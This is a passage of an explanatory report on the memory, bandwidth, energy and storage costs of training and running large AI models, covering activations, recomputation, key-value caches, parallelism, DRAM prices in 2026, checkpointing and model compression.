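| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

Two A100s could hold the weights, but the full training state would fill 14. Baidu researchers found in 2019 that, for large networks, the total memory is proportional to N.

Training also stores each layer's outputs, called activations, for the backward pass. They depend on the depth and width of the network and on the amount of text in each batch. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derived a formula for one transformer layer:

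bytes = s·b·h·(34 + 5·a·s/h)

Here s is the number of tokens in a passage, b is the number of passages processed at once, h is the width, and a is the number of attention heads, each of which compares the tokens separately. The 34 covers the outputs of the layer's ordinary steps. The other term covers the scores from comparing every token with every other, so it quadruples when the passage doubles in length.

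GPT-3 has 96 layers, 96 attention heads per layer and a width of 12,288. For one passage of 2,048 tokens, the bracketed term is 114 and each layer stores 2.9 GB, so the whole network stores 275 GB. Each additional passage in the batch adds 275 GB.

Activations can take more memory than everything else in a small model. GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights take 3 GB, and its full training state takes 24 GB. But Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that its activations take about 60 GB for 32 passages of about a thousand tokens, so it could not train on a GPU with 32 GB. Temporary copies of the gradients can take another 6 GB. Free memory can also be split into pieces too small to use, and in extreme cases the researchers' training runs failed with over 30 per cent of the memory still free.

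### Recomputing activations instead of storing them

Training can discard most activations and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, worked out how many to keep in a network of n equal layers:

1. Divide the layers into k groups. In the forward pass, keep only the output of each group, which makes k stored outputs.
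2. In the backward pass, start with the last group. Rerun its layers from the stored output of the group before, and keep all n/k of their outputs until the gradients for that group are finished. Then move to the group before it.
3. The most that training holds at once is therefore about k + n/k outputs.
4. This is smallest when k = √n, which gives 2√n.

With gradient checkpointing, a network of 100 layers holds about 20 outputs in memory instead of 100. This requires one extra forward pass, which is about a third of the arithmetic in a training step, so the total rises by about a third. Chen and colleagues cut the activation memory of a 1,000-layer ResNet from 48 GB to 7 GB, and training took about 30 per cent longer.

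Applying the method again inside each group saves even more memory. In the extreme case, training a network of n layers requires storing about log₂ n outputs, or about 10 for 1,000 layers. The forward pass then takes about log₂ n times as much arithmetic, so Chen and colleagues doubted that this version would be common.

In a transformer, the simplest choice is to keep only the input to each layer, which takes 2·s·b·h bytes, and recompute the rest. That reduces GPT-3's 275 GB per passage to about 5 GB, but Korthikanti and colleagues measured 30 to 40 per cent more training time. They found that recomputing only the attention scores takes less time. These scores make up 70 per cent of GPT-3's activations but take little arithmetic, so recomputing them adds only 2.7 per cent to the FLOPs. It added 7 per cent to the time per layer for a model with 22 billion parameters and 2 per cent for the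 largest models. Combined with a better way of dividing activations among chips, it made a model with 530 billion parameters train 29 per cent faster than full recomputation did.

### What a model in use holds in memory

Inference needs no gradients, optimiser state or stored activations, so a model in use takes far less memory than the same model in training. This difference shaped some early designs. According to Grosse, GoogLeNet's designers wanted to train it on a large cluster and run it on a phone, so they cut parameters aggressively but could still use many units.

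Language models also need a large amount of memory for the key-value cache. To produce a token, each layer of a transformer uses two lists of numbers for every earlier token: a key, which it compares with the new token, and a value, which carries the information to pass on. The model stores these lists in the cache to avoid recalculating them for every new token. The cache grows with the combined length of the prompt and the answer.

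In GPT-3, each key and each value has as many numbers as the layer is wide. At 2 bytes per number, one token's keys and values across all 96 layers take 2 × 2 × 96 × 12,288 bytes, or 4.7 megabytes (MB). The next table uses the same arithmetic, and the formula for activations, for the four models that Korthikanti and colleagues tested, all with passages of 2,048 tokens.

| Parameters | Weights at 2 bytes | Training state | Activations per passage | Key-value cache per passage |
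|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 billion | 44 GB | 352 GB | 85 GB | 2.4 GB |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 350 GB | 2,800 GB | 275 GB | 9.7 GB |
| 530 billion | 1,060 GB | 8,480 GB | 432 GB | 18 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 16,000 GB | 658 GB | 27 GB |

From the smallest model to the largest, the weights grow 45-fold, but the activations grow about 8-fold and the cache 11-fold. By Mehta's approximation, a transformer with L layers and width h has N ≈ 12·L·h² parameters, so N grows with the square of the width, while the memory per passage grows roughly in proportion to the width. The weights take 24·L·h² bytes and the cache takes 4·L·h bytes per token, so the cache overtakes the weights beyond 6h tokens. For GPT-3 that is about 74,000 tokens, or 36 full passages at once.

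Long prompts and answers therefore make memory a limit even when the model itself fits easily. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, point out that reasoning models particularly strain memory because they write long chains of thought before answering. Sparse models also need all their weights in memory, even though each token uses only a small fraction of them. At 2 bytes each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take 5.6 TB.

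### When a model outgrows one chip

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that every two years between 2018 and 2022, the largest transformers grew about 410-fold, while the memory of a single GPU only doubled. Models quickly became too large for one chip, so developers divide the work among many. They do this in three main ways, all of which require the chips to exchange data.

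Splitting by data gives every chip a complete copy of the model and its own share of the batch. The chips then average their gradients, so every copy receives the same update. This speeds up training, but each chip still needs enough memory for all the weights, gradients and optimiser state. The batch also has to grow with the number of chips, and *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) notes that too large a batch harms the model's quality.

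Rajbhandari and colleagues removed the duplication with a method called ZeRO. In its fullest form, each of eight chips permanently stores only an eighth of the weights, gradients and optimiser state. In both the forward and backward passes, the chips send one another their parts of a layer's weights before computing it, then discard the parts they received. Each chip sends 1.5 times as much data as it would if every chip kept a full copy.

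**Splitting by layer.** Each chip holds a group of consecutive layers, sends its output to the next chip and receives gradients back. Little data moves between chips, but each chip is idle until the previous one has finished. To keep all the chips busy, developers feed in several small batches one after another. The first chip must then store activations for all of them until the gradients return. With eight chips and eight small batches, it stores activations for an eighth of the layers but for eight batches, so splitting by layer saves memory on weights but not on activations.

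Splitting a model within layers puts part of every weight matrix on each chip. This divides both the weights and most of the activations among the chips, but they must communicate to combine their partial results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice more in the backward pass.

The table applies the formulas of Mehta and of Korthikanti and colleagues to a model the size of GPT-3 on eight chips, with 64 passages per training step.

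| Split | Training state per chip | Data each chip sends per step |
|---|---|---|
| By data | 2,800 GB | 610 GB |
| By data, with ZeRO | 350 GB | 920 GB |
| By layer | 350 GB | 6 GB |
| Within layers | 350 GB | 2,200 GB |

Splitting the work by data requires the same amount of traffic between chips however many passages each step contains, because the gradients are always the same size. Splitting within layers requires more traffic with every added passage, so developers usually limit this method to a few chips with very fast connections, such as the eight in one server. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split a model of 40 billion parameters within layers across two machines, each GPU ran at less than 5 per cent of its peak speed.

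Even 350 GB is too much for one A100, so developers combine the methods. Korthikanti's team split each layer of the 530-billion-parameter model among 8 GPUs and divided the layers among 35 of these groups, so one copy took 280 GPUs. They ran eight copies, each on its own share of the data, using 2,240 GPUs in total. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, ran a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs at 52 per cent of their peak speed. Losing about half the peak speed is therefore normal even for a well-organised split, though communication is only one of the reasons.

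A developer with few chips can instead keep part of the training state in the computer's ordinary memory and fetch it when needed. This is slow because the connection has little bandwidth. Rajbhandari and colleagues cite a case in which transfers took up to half of the training time.

### Why reading memory takes time

As in training, a chip waits for its memory when it does too few FLOPs per byte it reads. When a model processes a prompt, it handles all the tokens together, so one read of a weight serves many tokens. When it writes an answer, it must finish each token before starting the next, so it has to read every weight again for each token.

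When a model generates text for a single user, it uses each 2-byte weight it reads for one multiply-add, or 2 FLOPs, which is 1 FLOP per byte. An A100 can do 312 trillion FLOPs a second but read at most about 2 trillion bytes, so it needs about 150 FLOPs per byte to stay busy. Serving many users at once helps because they can share each read of a weight. But each user also needs a key-value cache, so memory capacity limits how many users can share a read. Five A100s could hold GPT-3's 350 GB of weights and have 50 GB left, enough for the caches of five passages of 2,048 tokens. Including cache reads, the chips would do about 4 FLOPs per byte, or 3 per cent of what their arithmetic units could handle.

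Gholami and colleagues saw the effect on an ordinary Intel processor. GPT-2 writes text one token at a time, while BERT-Base, a model of about the same size, processes a whole passage at once. The two do roughly the same amount of arithmetic per passage, but GPT-2 took much longer because it had to read far more from memory.

Newer chips make the imbalance worse. Gholami and colleagues found that every two years, the peak arithmetic speed of server chips tripled, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of connections between chips grew 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, these rates compound to about 60,000-fold, 100-fold and 30-fold, respectively. Splitting a model across chips therefore relies on the connections between them, which have improved the most slowly of the three.

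Ma and Patterson report a smaller gap for Nvidia's GPUs between 2012 and 2022, when arithmetic speed rose 80-fold and bandwidth 17-fold. They counted only arithmetic on 8-byte numbers, which leaves out the gain from switching to shorter ones. Gholami and colleagues credit that switch with more than a tenfold increase in arithmetic speed, so it probably explains much of the difference between the two estimates. Both show bandwidth growing more slowly than arithmetic speed.

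Large AI chips now use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. Between the first generation in 2013 and HBM4 in 2026, the maximum bandwidth of one stack rose from 128 to 2,048 GB a second and its maximum capacity from 4 to 64 GB. Both grew 16-fold, so reading a full stack still takes about a thirtieth of a second. Because generating each token requires reading all the weights, a model whose weights fill a chip's memory can give one user at most about 30 tokens a second in either generation. Faster answers require spreading the model over more chips than are needed to hold it.

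The chip companies Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid the problem by filling their processors with on-chip memory, which is much faster but takes up more space. Ma and Patterson write that language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory, and both companies had to add ordinary memory.

### Why reading memory takes energy

Moving a number to the arithmetic units can take far more energy than doing arithmetic with it. The usual figures, which Han reproduces in his lecture, are those Mark Horowitz published in 2014 for chips made with 45-nanometre technology. They are in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule.

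| Operation at 45 nanometres | Energy |
|---|---|
| Adding two 4-byte numbers | 0.9 pJ |
| Multiplying two 4-byte numbers | 3.7 pJ |
| Reading 4 bytes from on-chip memory | 5 pJ |
| Reading 4 bytes from main memory | 640 pJ |

In the 2014 figures, a read from main memory took about 170 times as much energy as a multiplication. Newer figures can be calculated from Ma and Patterson's rough comparison of memory types by dividing the power each type uses by the number of bytes it moves per second. Moving 4 bytes takes about 940 pJ with DDR5 (the ordinary memory of servers and PCs), 235 pJ with LPDDR5 (a low-power type) and 98 pJ with HBM4. These figures include everything the memory module does at full speed, so they are not strictly comparable with the 2014 ones.

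HBM has therefore cut the energy of a read severalfold, but reading still takes much more energy than arithmetic. To produce one token for one user, a 70-billion-parameter model has to read 140 GB of weights, which takes about 3.4 joules from HBM4. The 70 billion multiply-adds would take only about 0.1 joules even on 2014 chips, at 1.5 pJ per 2-byte multiply-add, and newer chips need less. Serving many users at once divides the energy of reading the weights among them, but not the energy of reading each user's cache.

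### Supply and prices in 2026

In 2026 memory became scarce and expensive. HBM, DDR5 and LPDDR5 are all types of DRAM, the technology behind nearly all main memory. Worldwide DRAM revenue reached nearly 200 billion dollars in the third quarter, 369 per cent more than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4 per cent, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price per byte must therefore have risen about 4.5-fold.

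凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), which covers the same figures, gives an average price of 1.9 dollars per gigabit, or about 15 dollars per gigabyte. At that price, the 1,120 GB needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about 17,000 dollars. HBM costs more. The research firm TrendForce expects HBM4 to sell for 3 to 5.50 dollars per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At those prices, the same amount of memory would cost 27,000 to 49,000 dollars.

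HBM revenue nearly doubled in a year, but revenue from DDR memory rose 500 per cent, so HBM was not the main cause of the surge. Counterpoint attributes the rise in DDR revenue to AI agents, which need more ordinary processors alongside the GPUs. Cloud companies used to install one processor for every four GPUs and now install one for every two. Each processor in Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems comes with 1.5 TB of memory.

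TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will account for 47 per cent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. TrendForce also expects their total capital spending to grow by 50 per cent in 2027. Spending on memory would then more than double, while spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 9 per cent.

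DRAM prices are rising more slowly. TrendForce expects contract prices for DRAM, including HBM, to rise by 15 to 20 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Long-term agreements cap the price of nearly half the volume, and makers of PCs and phones can hardly absorb further increases. For ordinary DRAM, TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for 2027 add up to a further rise of 8 to 31 per cent over the year.

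Forecasts of supply differ. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Siu Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent for two to three quarters. Five weeks later, TrendForce expected shipments to grow as suppliers expand. Counterpoint expects little relief soon because most of the large new factories will not start production until 2028.

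Ma and Patterson report that the price of HBM per gigabyte had already risen by 35 per cent between 2023 and 2025, before the surge, because taller stacks are harder to make. The price of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. They expect the two prices to diverge again after the shortage ends, so the memory that large models depend on most would keep getting more expensive while ordinary memory gets cheaper.

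## The cost in disk storage

Developers use disks to hold training data, save copies of a model during training, and store and distribute the finished weights. Disks cost far less than the chips that train a model, but slow storage can leave thousands of those chips idle.

### How many bytes the data takes

The table lists training datasets from handwritten digits to a mix of text, images, audio and video. A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 TB.

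| Dataset | Size on disk | Bytes per example |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 60 MB | about 900 |
| ImageNet contest images | 50 GB | about 42,000 |
| ByteDance, text | 20 TB | – |
| Apertus, text | 63 TB | about 4 |
| ByteDance, text, images, audio and video | 6 PB | – |

The first two sizes are from Grosse. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Apertus, an open Swiss language model with 70 billion parameters. *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses training runs at the Chinese company ByteDance.

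An image collection's size on disk depends on how the pictures are stored. OpenSFS (2026), in slides on the MLPerf Storage benchmark, gives 150 KB per ImageNet picture. At that size, the 1.28 million training images take about 190 GB, nearly four times Grosse's figure.

Text is far more compact. Coles's team turned all the Apertus text into tokens before training, which took the equivalent of one computer working for about 60 hours. At up to 72 million tokens a second, that makes at most 15.6 trillion tokens, at about 4 bytes each.

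Developers collect more text than they keep. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that only 10 to 40 per cent of the text on the indexed web is good enough for training, so the raw text takes 2.5 to 10 times as much space as the filtered text. Even the raw text comes to only 1.75 PB, less than a third the size of ByteDance's mixed dataset.

### Why text is easy to read fast enough

Training Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters, takes 6 × 70 billion, or 420 billion, FLOPs per token. A token is about 4 bytes of text, so training takes about 105 billion FLOPs for each byte read. Coles and colleagues measured 723 tokens a second per chip on 4,096 chips. Each chip therefore needs about 3 KB of text a second, and all of them together need about 12 MB a second, which one ordinary hard disk can supply.

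Training on images requires reading data much faster than training on text. One training pass of ResNet-50 over an image takes about 23 billion FLOPs, an eighteenth of what Apertus takes for a token, but the image takes up 37,500 times as many bytes as the token. A chip training ResNet-50 at the same arithmetic speed as the Apertus chips would have to read about 2 GB of images a second, 700,000 times as much data as it would for text.

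Larger language models read text more slowly, because the arithmetic per token grows with N while each token stays at 4 bytes. When Coles's team moved from the 70-billion-parameter model to one with 8 billion, the smaller model read text so much faster that storage problems the team thought it had solved came back, even though the run used fewer computers.

Those problems arose because thousands of processes read the same files at once, on disks shared with other scientists' jobs, and the speed of early Apertus runs varied widely as a result. The total number of bytes had little to do with it. The team moved the text to flash storage, which handles many small reads better.

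With video, preparing the data takes much longer than reading it from disk. At ByteDance, each computer in a large multimodal run needed about 20 MB for an 18-second training step and read it in about 13 milliseconds. Decoding and resizing the images and video then took 5 seconds on average. One computer that received a 162 MB sample took 41.5 seconds to process it, and every other computer had to wait. Such waits wasted over 10,000 GPU-hours a day.

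Decoding all the video in advance would avoid training delays, but decoded video takes more than 40 times the space of encoded video, so a 6 PB collection could grow to hundreds of petabytes. Chen and colleagues instead used idle processors in the storage servers to decode each sample shortly before training needed it, which cut the delays by 63 per cent.

### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state that lets a run resume after a failure. It holds the 4-byte copy of every weight and Adam's two 4-byte running averages, for a total of 12 bytes per parameter, plus small items such as the position in the dataset. It can leave out the gradients, which each step recomputes, and the 2-byte weights, which the program can recreate from the 4-byte copy.

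At about 12 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of Llama 3.1's 405 billion parameters would take 4.9 TB. Real checkpoints are close to this ratio. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a training run on 504 GPUs in which each checkpoint of a 102-billion-parameter model took 1.3 TB, or 12.7 bytes per parameter. In MLPerf Storage, the assumed checkpoint size for a 405-billion-parameter model is 5.29 TB, or about 13 bytes per parameter.

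Checkpoints can easily take more disk space than the training text. At 4 bytes per token, the 16 trillion tokens that trained Llama 3.1 take 64 TB, the same as 13 of its checkpoints. The run that Lablup studied saved 523 checkpoints in 55 days, and disk use grew by about 510 TB, mostly from checkpoints. That is only enough space for about 390 checkpoints, so the operators probably deleted the rest.

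### How failures decide when to save

The chips in a large run work in lockstep, so one broken chip can stop them all, and the run loses all work since its last checkpoint. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or one every 3.1 hours. That is about one interruption per GPU every 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. StorageNewsletter (2025) calculates that, at the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would fail every half-hour and one of a million every three minutes.

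Saving often wastes time on saving, and saving rarely wastes more work after a failure. The Young–Daly formula finds the best compromise:

1. If each save pauses training for δ seconds and the run saves every T seconds, saving takes a share δ/T of the time.
2. If failures come every M seconds on average, each one destroys about T/2 seconds of work, a share T/(2M).
3. The sum is smallest when the two shares are equal, which gives T = √(2δM). The total loss is then √(2δ/M).

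In Lablup's run, a save paused training for about 18 seconds and failures came every 56 hours, so the best interval between saves was 45 minutes. The operators saved every 134 minutes for most of the run and lost about 2.2 per cent of their time instead of 1.3 per cent. The table applies the same 18-second pause to larger clusters.

| Chips | Time between failures | Best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
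| 504 (Lablup) | 56 hours | 45 minutes | 1.3% |
| 16,384 (Llama 3) | 3.1 hours | 11 minutes | 6% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 4 minutes | 14% |
| 1 million | 3 minutes | 80 seconds | 45% |

The last row is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that saves are short compared with the time between failures. The formula also leaves out restart time. Lablup found that loading the checkpoint and the data took 33 minutes on average, so a cluster that failed every half-hour would hardly make progress.

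Published checkpoint intervals fall between the extremes. Apertus saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, which is about 24 minutes at full speed on 4,096 chips. ByteDance's large text model saved checkpoints of 5 to 10 TB about every 28 minutes. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives the same formula for Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model, and reports an interval of 48 minutes.

Researchers are trying to make both saves and restarts faster. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps small, frequent saves in the memory of the training computers and sends only the occasional full checkpoint to remote disks. On models of up to 40 billion parameters, a checkpoint took less than 10 seconds. *Checkmate* (2025) uses a separate group of ordinary processors that receives the gradients over the network and applies them to its own copy of the model, so the copy stays up to date at every step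 while the GPUs keep training.

### The storage behind large runs

| System | GPUs | Capacity | Capacity per GPU | Top read speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's earlier research cluster | 6,080 | 185 PB | 30 TB | – |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 240 PB | 15 TB | 7 TB a second |
| DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer 2 | 10,000 | 46 PB | 4.6 TB | 6.6 TB a second |
| Lablup's cluster | 504 | 2.3 PB | 4.5 TB | 0.7 TB a second |

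The first row comes from Blocks and Files' *Meta superintelligence push to drive huge demand for storage*, and the DeepSeek row comes from Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek releases powerful new parallel file system*. The Llama 3 speed is the system's peak for all traffic, and the Lablup speed is the design maximum.

The storage system used to train Llama 3 had 7,500 servers with flash drives and could sustain 2 TB a second. At that rate, a 4.9 TB checkpoint takes about 2.4 seconds to write. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes these short bursts of writing, which filled the system's whole bandwidth, as a major challenge. Reading the training text needed almost none of that bandwidth. The system's 240 PB could hold the text nearly 4,000 times over, but Meta's storage clusters serve many users at once.

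Organizations smaller than Meta can now write checkpoints quickly. At Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, an eighth of the Aurora supercomputer's main storage servers wrote a full Llama 3 405B checkpoint in under 10 seconds, according to ALCF's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI*. The best result in the benchmark's newest round was 877 GiB a second, according to StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0*. At that speed, writing the same checkpoint would take about 5 seconds.

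Training runs often get much less than the storage system's top speed. When Lablup's run restarted, it read at an average of 21.5 per cent of that speed. During saves, each write request spent 93 per cent of its time in a queue, so a faster network alone would have helped little.

Meta (2026) describes a redesigned storage system that aims to shorten waits for data. In the old system, a program requesting a file had to wait for lookups in several databases, some in other regions, which could take hundreds of milliseconds. The new system finds each piece of a file with a single lookup and sends the data straight from the storage servers to the GPU computers. Those computers also keep popular files in their spare memory, which serves about 80 per cent of requests. Researchers used to wait, sometimes for hours, while the system copied a dataset to the region where their GPUs were. Now training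 can start at once while the system fetches the data.

### Sending and loading the finished weights

A finished model needs only its weights, so at 2 bytes per weight it takes a sixth of the space of a checkpoint. Even so, Han named model size as the first challenge for deep learning in 2017, because large networks were hard to send to phones and cars as wireless updates. The table shows download times at 100 megabits a second, assuming 4 bytes per parameter for the first two networks and 2 for the others.

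| Model | Weights | Download time |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 240 MB | 19 seconds |
| VGG-19, 2014 | 576 MB | 46 seconds |
| Llama 2, 2023 | 140 GB | 3 hours |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | 810 GB | 18 hours |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | 5.6 TB | 5 days |

A data centre downloads a model once but has to load it onto each new server it starts. Loading Llama 3.1's weights over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes 11 minutes, and the server cannot answer requests until the weights have loaded.

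The layout of a model's files can greatly affect how long it takes to read its weights. ByteDance tests unfinished models in other data centres, so it first has to fetch the weights and merge them into a standard format. For one large multimodal model, this took just over two hours. Over 60 per cent of the blocks of weights were smaller than 16 KB, and fetching each block took several round trips of about a tenth of a second each. Once the merged files were in place, the test servers read 9 TB in 4 minutes. ByteDance now copies the checkpoints ahead of time in large pieces, which cut the merging time for this model by 71 per cent.

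### Has disk stayed cheap compared with computation?

In 2019, Hestness and colleagues omitted input and output from their hardware projections because they expected both to grow very slowly relative to computation. They reasoned that the amount of data a training step reads depends on the batch size, while the amount of arithmetic grows with both the batch size and the model size.

Training GPT-2 in 2019 took about 9 billion FLOPs per token, and training Kimi K3 takes about 620 billion, counting only its active parameters. The number of bytes read per FLOP in language model training has therefore fallen about 70-fold.

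Disk space has also grown more slowly than computation. Hestness's team wrote that the datasets of interest to industry in 2019 were 5 TB or more. The Apertus text is about 13 times that size and ByteDance's mixed dataset about 1,200 times, but computation for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year, or roughly 15,000-fold since 2020. If N and D both grow tenfold, the text, each checkpoint and the training state in memory take ten times the space, but the computation grows a hundredfold.

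The 2019 projection counted only the data that goes into and out of the model. It left out time spent waiting, as well as checkpoints, restarts and video decoding. Meta still lists storage among the main causes of idle GPUs, because storage, like memory bandwidth, has improved more slowly than computing speed. A one-minute wait on 16,384 GPUs wastes 273 GPU-hours.

Meta calls the cost of storage negligible beside that of GPUs, even with flash, which costs more per byte than hard disks. The flash shortage of 2026 may change this, but TrendForce's estimate of cloud companies' memory spending combines flash with DRAM, so it doesn't give the cost of storage alone. Electricity is a tighter limit for Meta, because its data centres increasingly run short of power before space, and storage uses power that could otherwise go to GPUs.

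## Methods that lower the costs, and whether they loosen the link

Developers have many ways to get the same performance with less computation, memory or disk space. The table sorts the methods by what they change.

| What changes | Method | Cost that falls | Cost that does not fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained network | Pruning, fewer bits per weight, distillation | Memory, disk space and energy in use | Training |
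| How much of the network each token uses | Mixture of experts | Computation | Memory and disk space |
| The split between N and D | A smaller model trained on more data | Computation and memory in use | Training computation, which rises |
| The examples | Data selection | Training computation | Collecting and scoring the data |
| The design and training method | Better architectures and schedules | Computation for a given performance | Total spending, so far |

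Several of these methods change the best ratio of N to D, but none seems to stop the best N from rising with D.

### Shrinking a trained network

AlexNet's weights take up 240 MB. Han, Mao and Dally (2015), in *Deep Compression*, cut them to 6.9 MB in three steps:

1. **Pruning.** They trained the network as usual, removed every weight smaller than a threshold, and trained the remaining weights further. AlexNet kept 11 per cent of its 61 million weights. The surviving weights are scattered, so the file also needs about 4 bits per weight to record the gap since the previous one.
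2. **Sharing values.** They sorted each layer's weights into groups of similar size and gave every weight in a group the same value. The file then holds each shared value once, plus a short code for each weight. Convolutional layers used 256 shared values, which take 8-bit codes, and fully connected layers used 32, which take 5-bit codes. Further training adjusted the shared values.
3. **Huffman coding.** This gives the most common codes the fewest bits. It saves another 20 to 30 per cent and loses no information.

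For a layer of n weights with b bits each and k shared values, the second step shrinks the layer by a factor of

n·b / (n·log₂k + k·b)

Sixteen 32-bit weights take 512 bits to store. If they share four values, each weight needs only a 2-bit code, and the total falls to 16 × 2 + 4 × 32 = 160 bits, a reduction by a factor of 3.2. In a layer with millions of weights, the shared values take up almost no space, so 5-bit codes reduce storage by a factor close to 32/5, or 6.4.

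The three steps made AlexNet 35 times smaller and VGG-16, a slightly shallower relative of VGG-19, 49 times smaller. Neither lost accuracy. Han's 2017 doctoral thesis reports reductions in size of 18 to 49 times across networks.

Most of the weights that pruning removed were in fully connected layers. It removed 96 per cent of the 103 million weights in VGG-16's largest layer, but only 16 per cent of those in AlexNet's first convolutional layer. ResNets have almost no fully connected weights, so they probably have less to prune.

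Compression reduces the memory needed to store a network and the computation needed to run it. It doesn't reduce the computation needed for training, because developers have to train the full network first and then retrain it each time they cut it down.

### Did the network have to be large?

Since AlexNet could lose 89 per cent of its weights, perhaps a small network could have learned the same task from the start. *SqueezeNet* (Iandola, Han and colleagues, 2016) describes one that did. Like GoogLeNet, the network uses 1-by-1 filters to reduce the number of channels before each heavier layer, which here mixes 1-by-1 and 3-by-3 filters. The first block reduces 96 channels to 16 and then produces 128. It has 11,920 parameters, whereas 128 ordinary 3-by-3 filters on all 96 channels would have about 111,000.

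SqueezeNet has no fully connected layers and only 1.25 million parameters, a forty-ninth of AlexNet's.

| Network | Size | Top-1 error on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 240 MB | 42.8% |
| AlexNet, compressed | 6.9 MB | 42.8% |
| SqueezeNet | 4.8 MB | 42.5% |
| SqueezeNet, compressed with 8-bit codes | 0.66 MB | 42.5% |

AlexNet therefore did not need fifty parameters per training image to reach its accuracy, since a better design reached it with one. Even SqueezeNet had more weights than it needed, and pruning removed two thirds of them. Its compressed form has about 4 bits per training image. Naming one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits, so the network is too small to have memorised the training labels and must have learned patterns that many images share.

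Extra size probably also makes training easier. Han and colleagues had to train AlexNet before they could tell which of its weights mattered. A larger network also gives gradient descent more ways to fit the data, and Hanada's nine-parameter network often failed to learn XOR even though it had enough capacity. Deep Compression doesn't test this explanation, because the surviving weights kept their learned values rather than starting again from random ones.

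SqueezeNet lowered the number of parameters needed for one level of accuracy on one dataset. Developers who wanted a lower error still used large networks such as ResNet-152, which has about as many parameters as AlexNet but less than a quarter of its top-5 error.

### Fewer bits and distillation in large models

The older idea of using fewer bits per weight, now usually called quantisation, carries over to large language models. Sardana, Portes and colleagues explain in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) that developers mostly train these models with 2-byte numbers and can then convert the weights to 8-bit or 4-bit integers, which also run more efficiently on the same chips. A model with 70 billion parameters shrinks from 140 GB to 70 GB at 8 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits, so either quantised version fits on a single A100. At 4 bits, Kimi K3's weights would take 1.4 TB instead of 5.6 TB. Quantisation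 also reduces the number of bytes the chip reads for each token it generates.

Quantizing a model to eight bits usually reduces its accuracy only slightly. Quantizing to four bits can reduce it more, depending on the model, the conversion method and the task. Pruning individual weights is less common in large models, partly because GPUs multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and gain little from scattered zeros.

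Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. At each position in the text, the student can learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the correct token alone. The small network that Kim and colleagues trained on text from eight other networks benefited in a similar way.

Distillation produces a student model that takes less computation to run, but it requires a teacher model that takes a lot of computation to train. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that developers can cut the computation for inference about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much for training, through distillation and longer training runs. This is worthwhile only for a model that many people will use.

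Neither quantisation nor distillation lowers the best parameter count N for training. Quantisation reduces the memory and compute each parameter needs, which makes a larger N more practical, and distillation needs a large model from which to train the small one.

### Using part of the network for each token

Mixture-of-experts models, a sparse design used in many recent language models, cut computation in both training and use. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model with 23 mixture-of-experts layers. In each layer, a small component called a router picks 6 of 128 experts for each token, and one larger expert processes every token.

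| Part of the model | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts that the router chooses | 29.37 billion | 1.38 billion |
| Experts that process every token | 0.46 billion | 0.46 billion |
| Everything else | 1.92 billion | 1.48 billion |
| Whole model | 31.75 billion | 3.31 billion |

The active count leaves out the input embeddings, which the model only looks up. Computation depends on the active parameters, so generating a token takes about 6.6 billion FLOPs, a tenth of what a dense model of the same total size would need, since a dense model uses all its weights for every token. But the router may pick any expert for the next token, so the chips have to hold all 31.75 billion parameters, or about 64 GB at 2 bytes each. Disk space also depends on the total.

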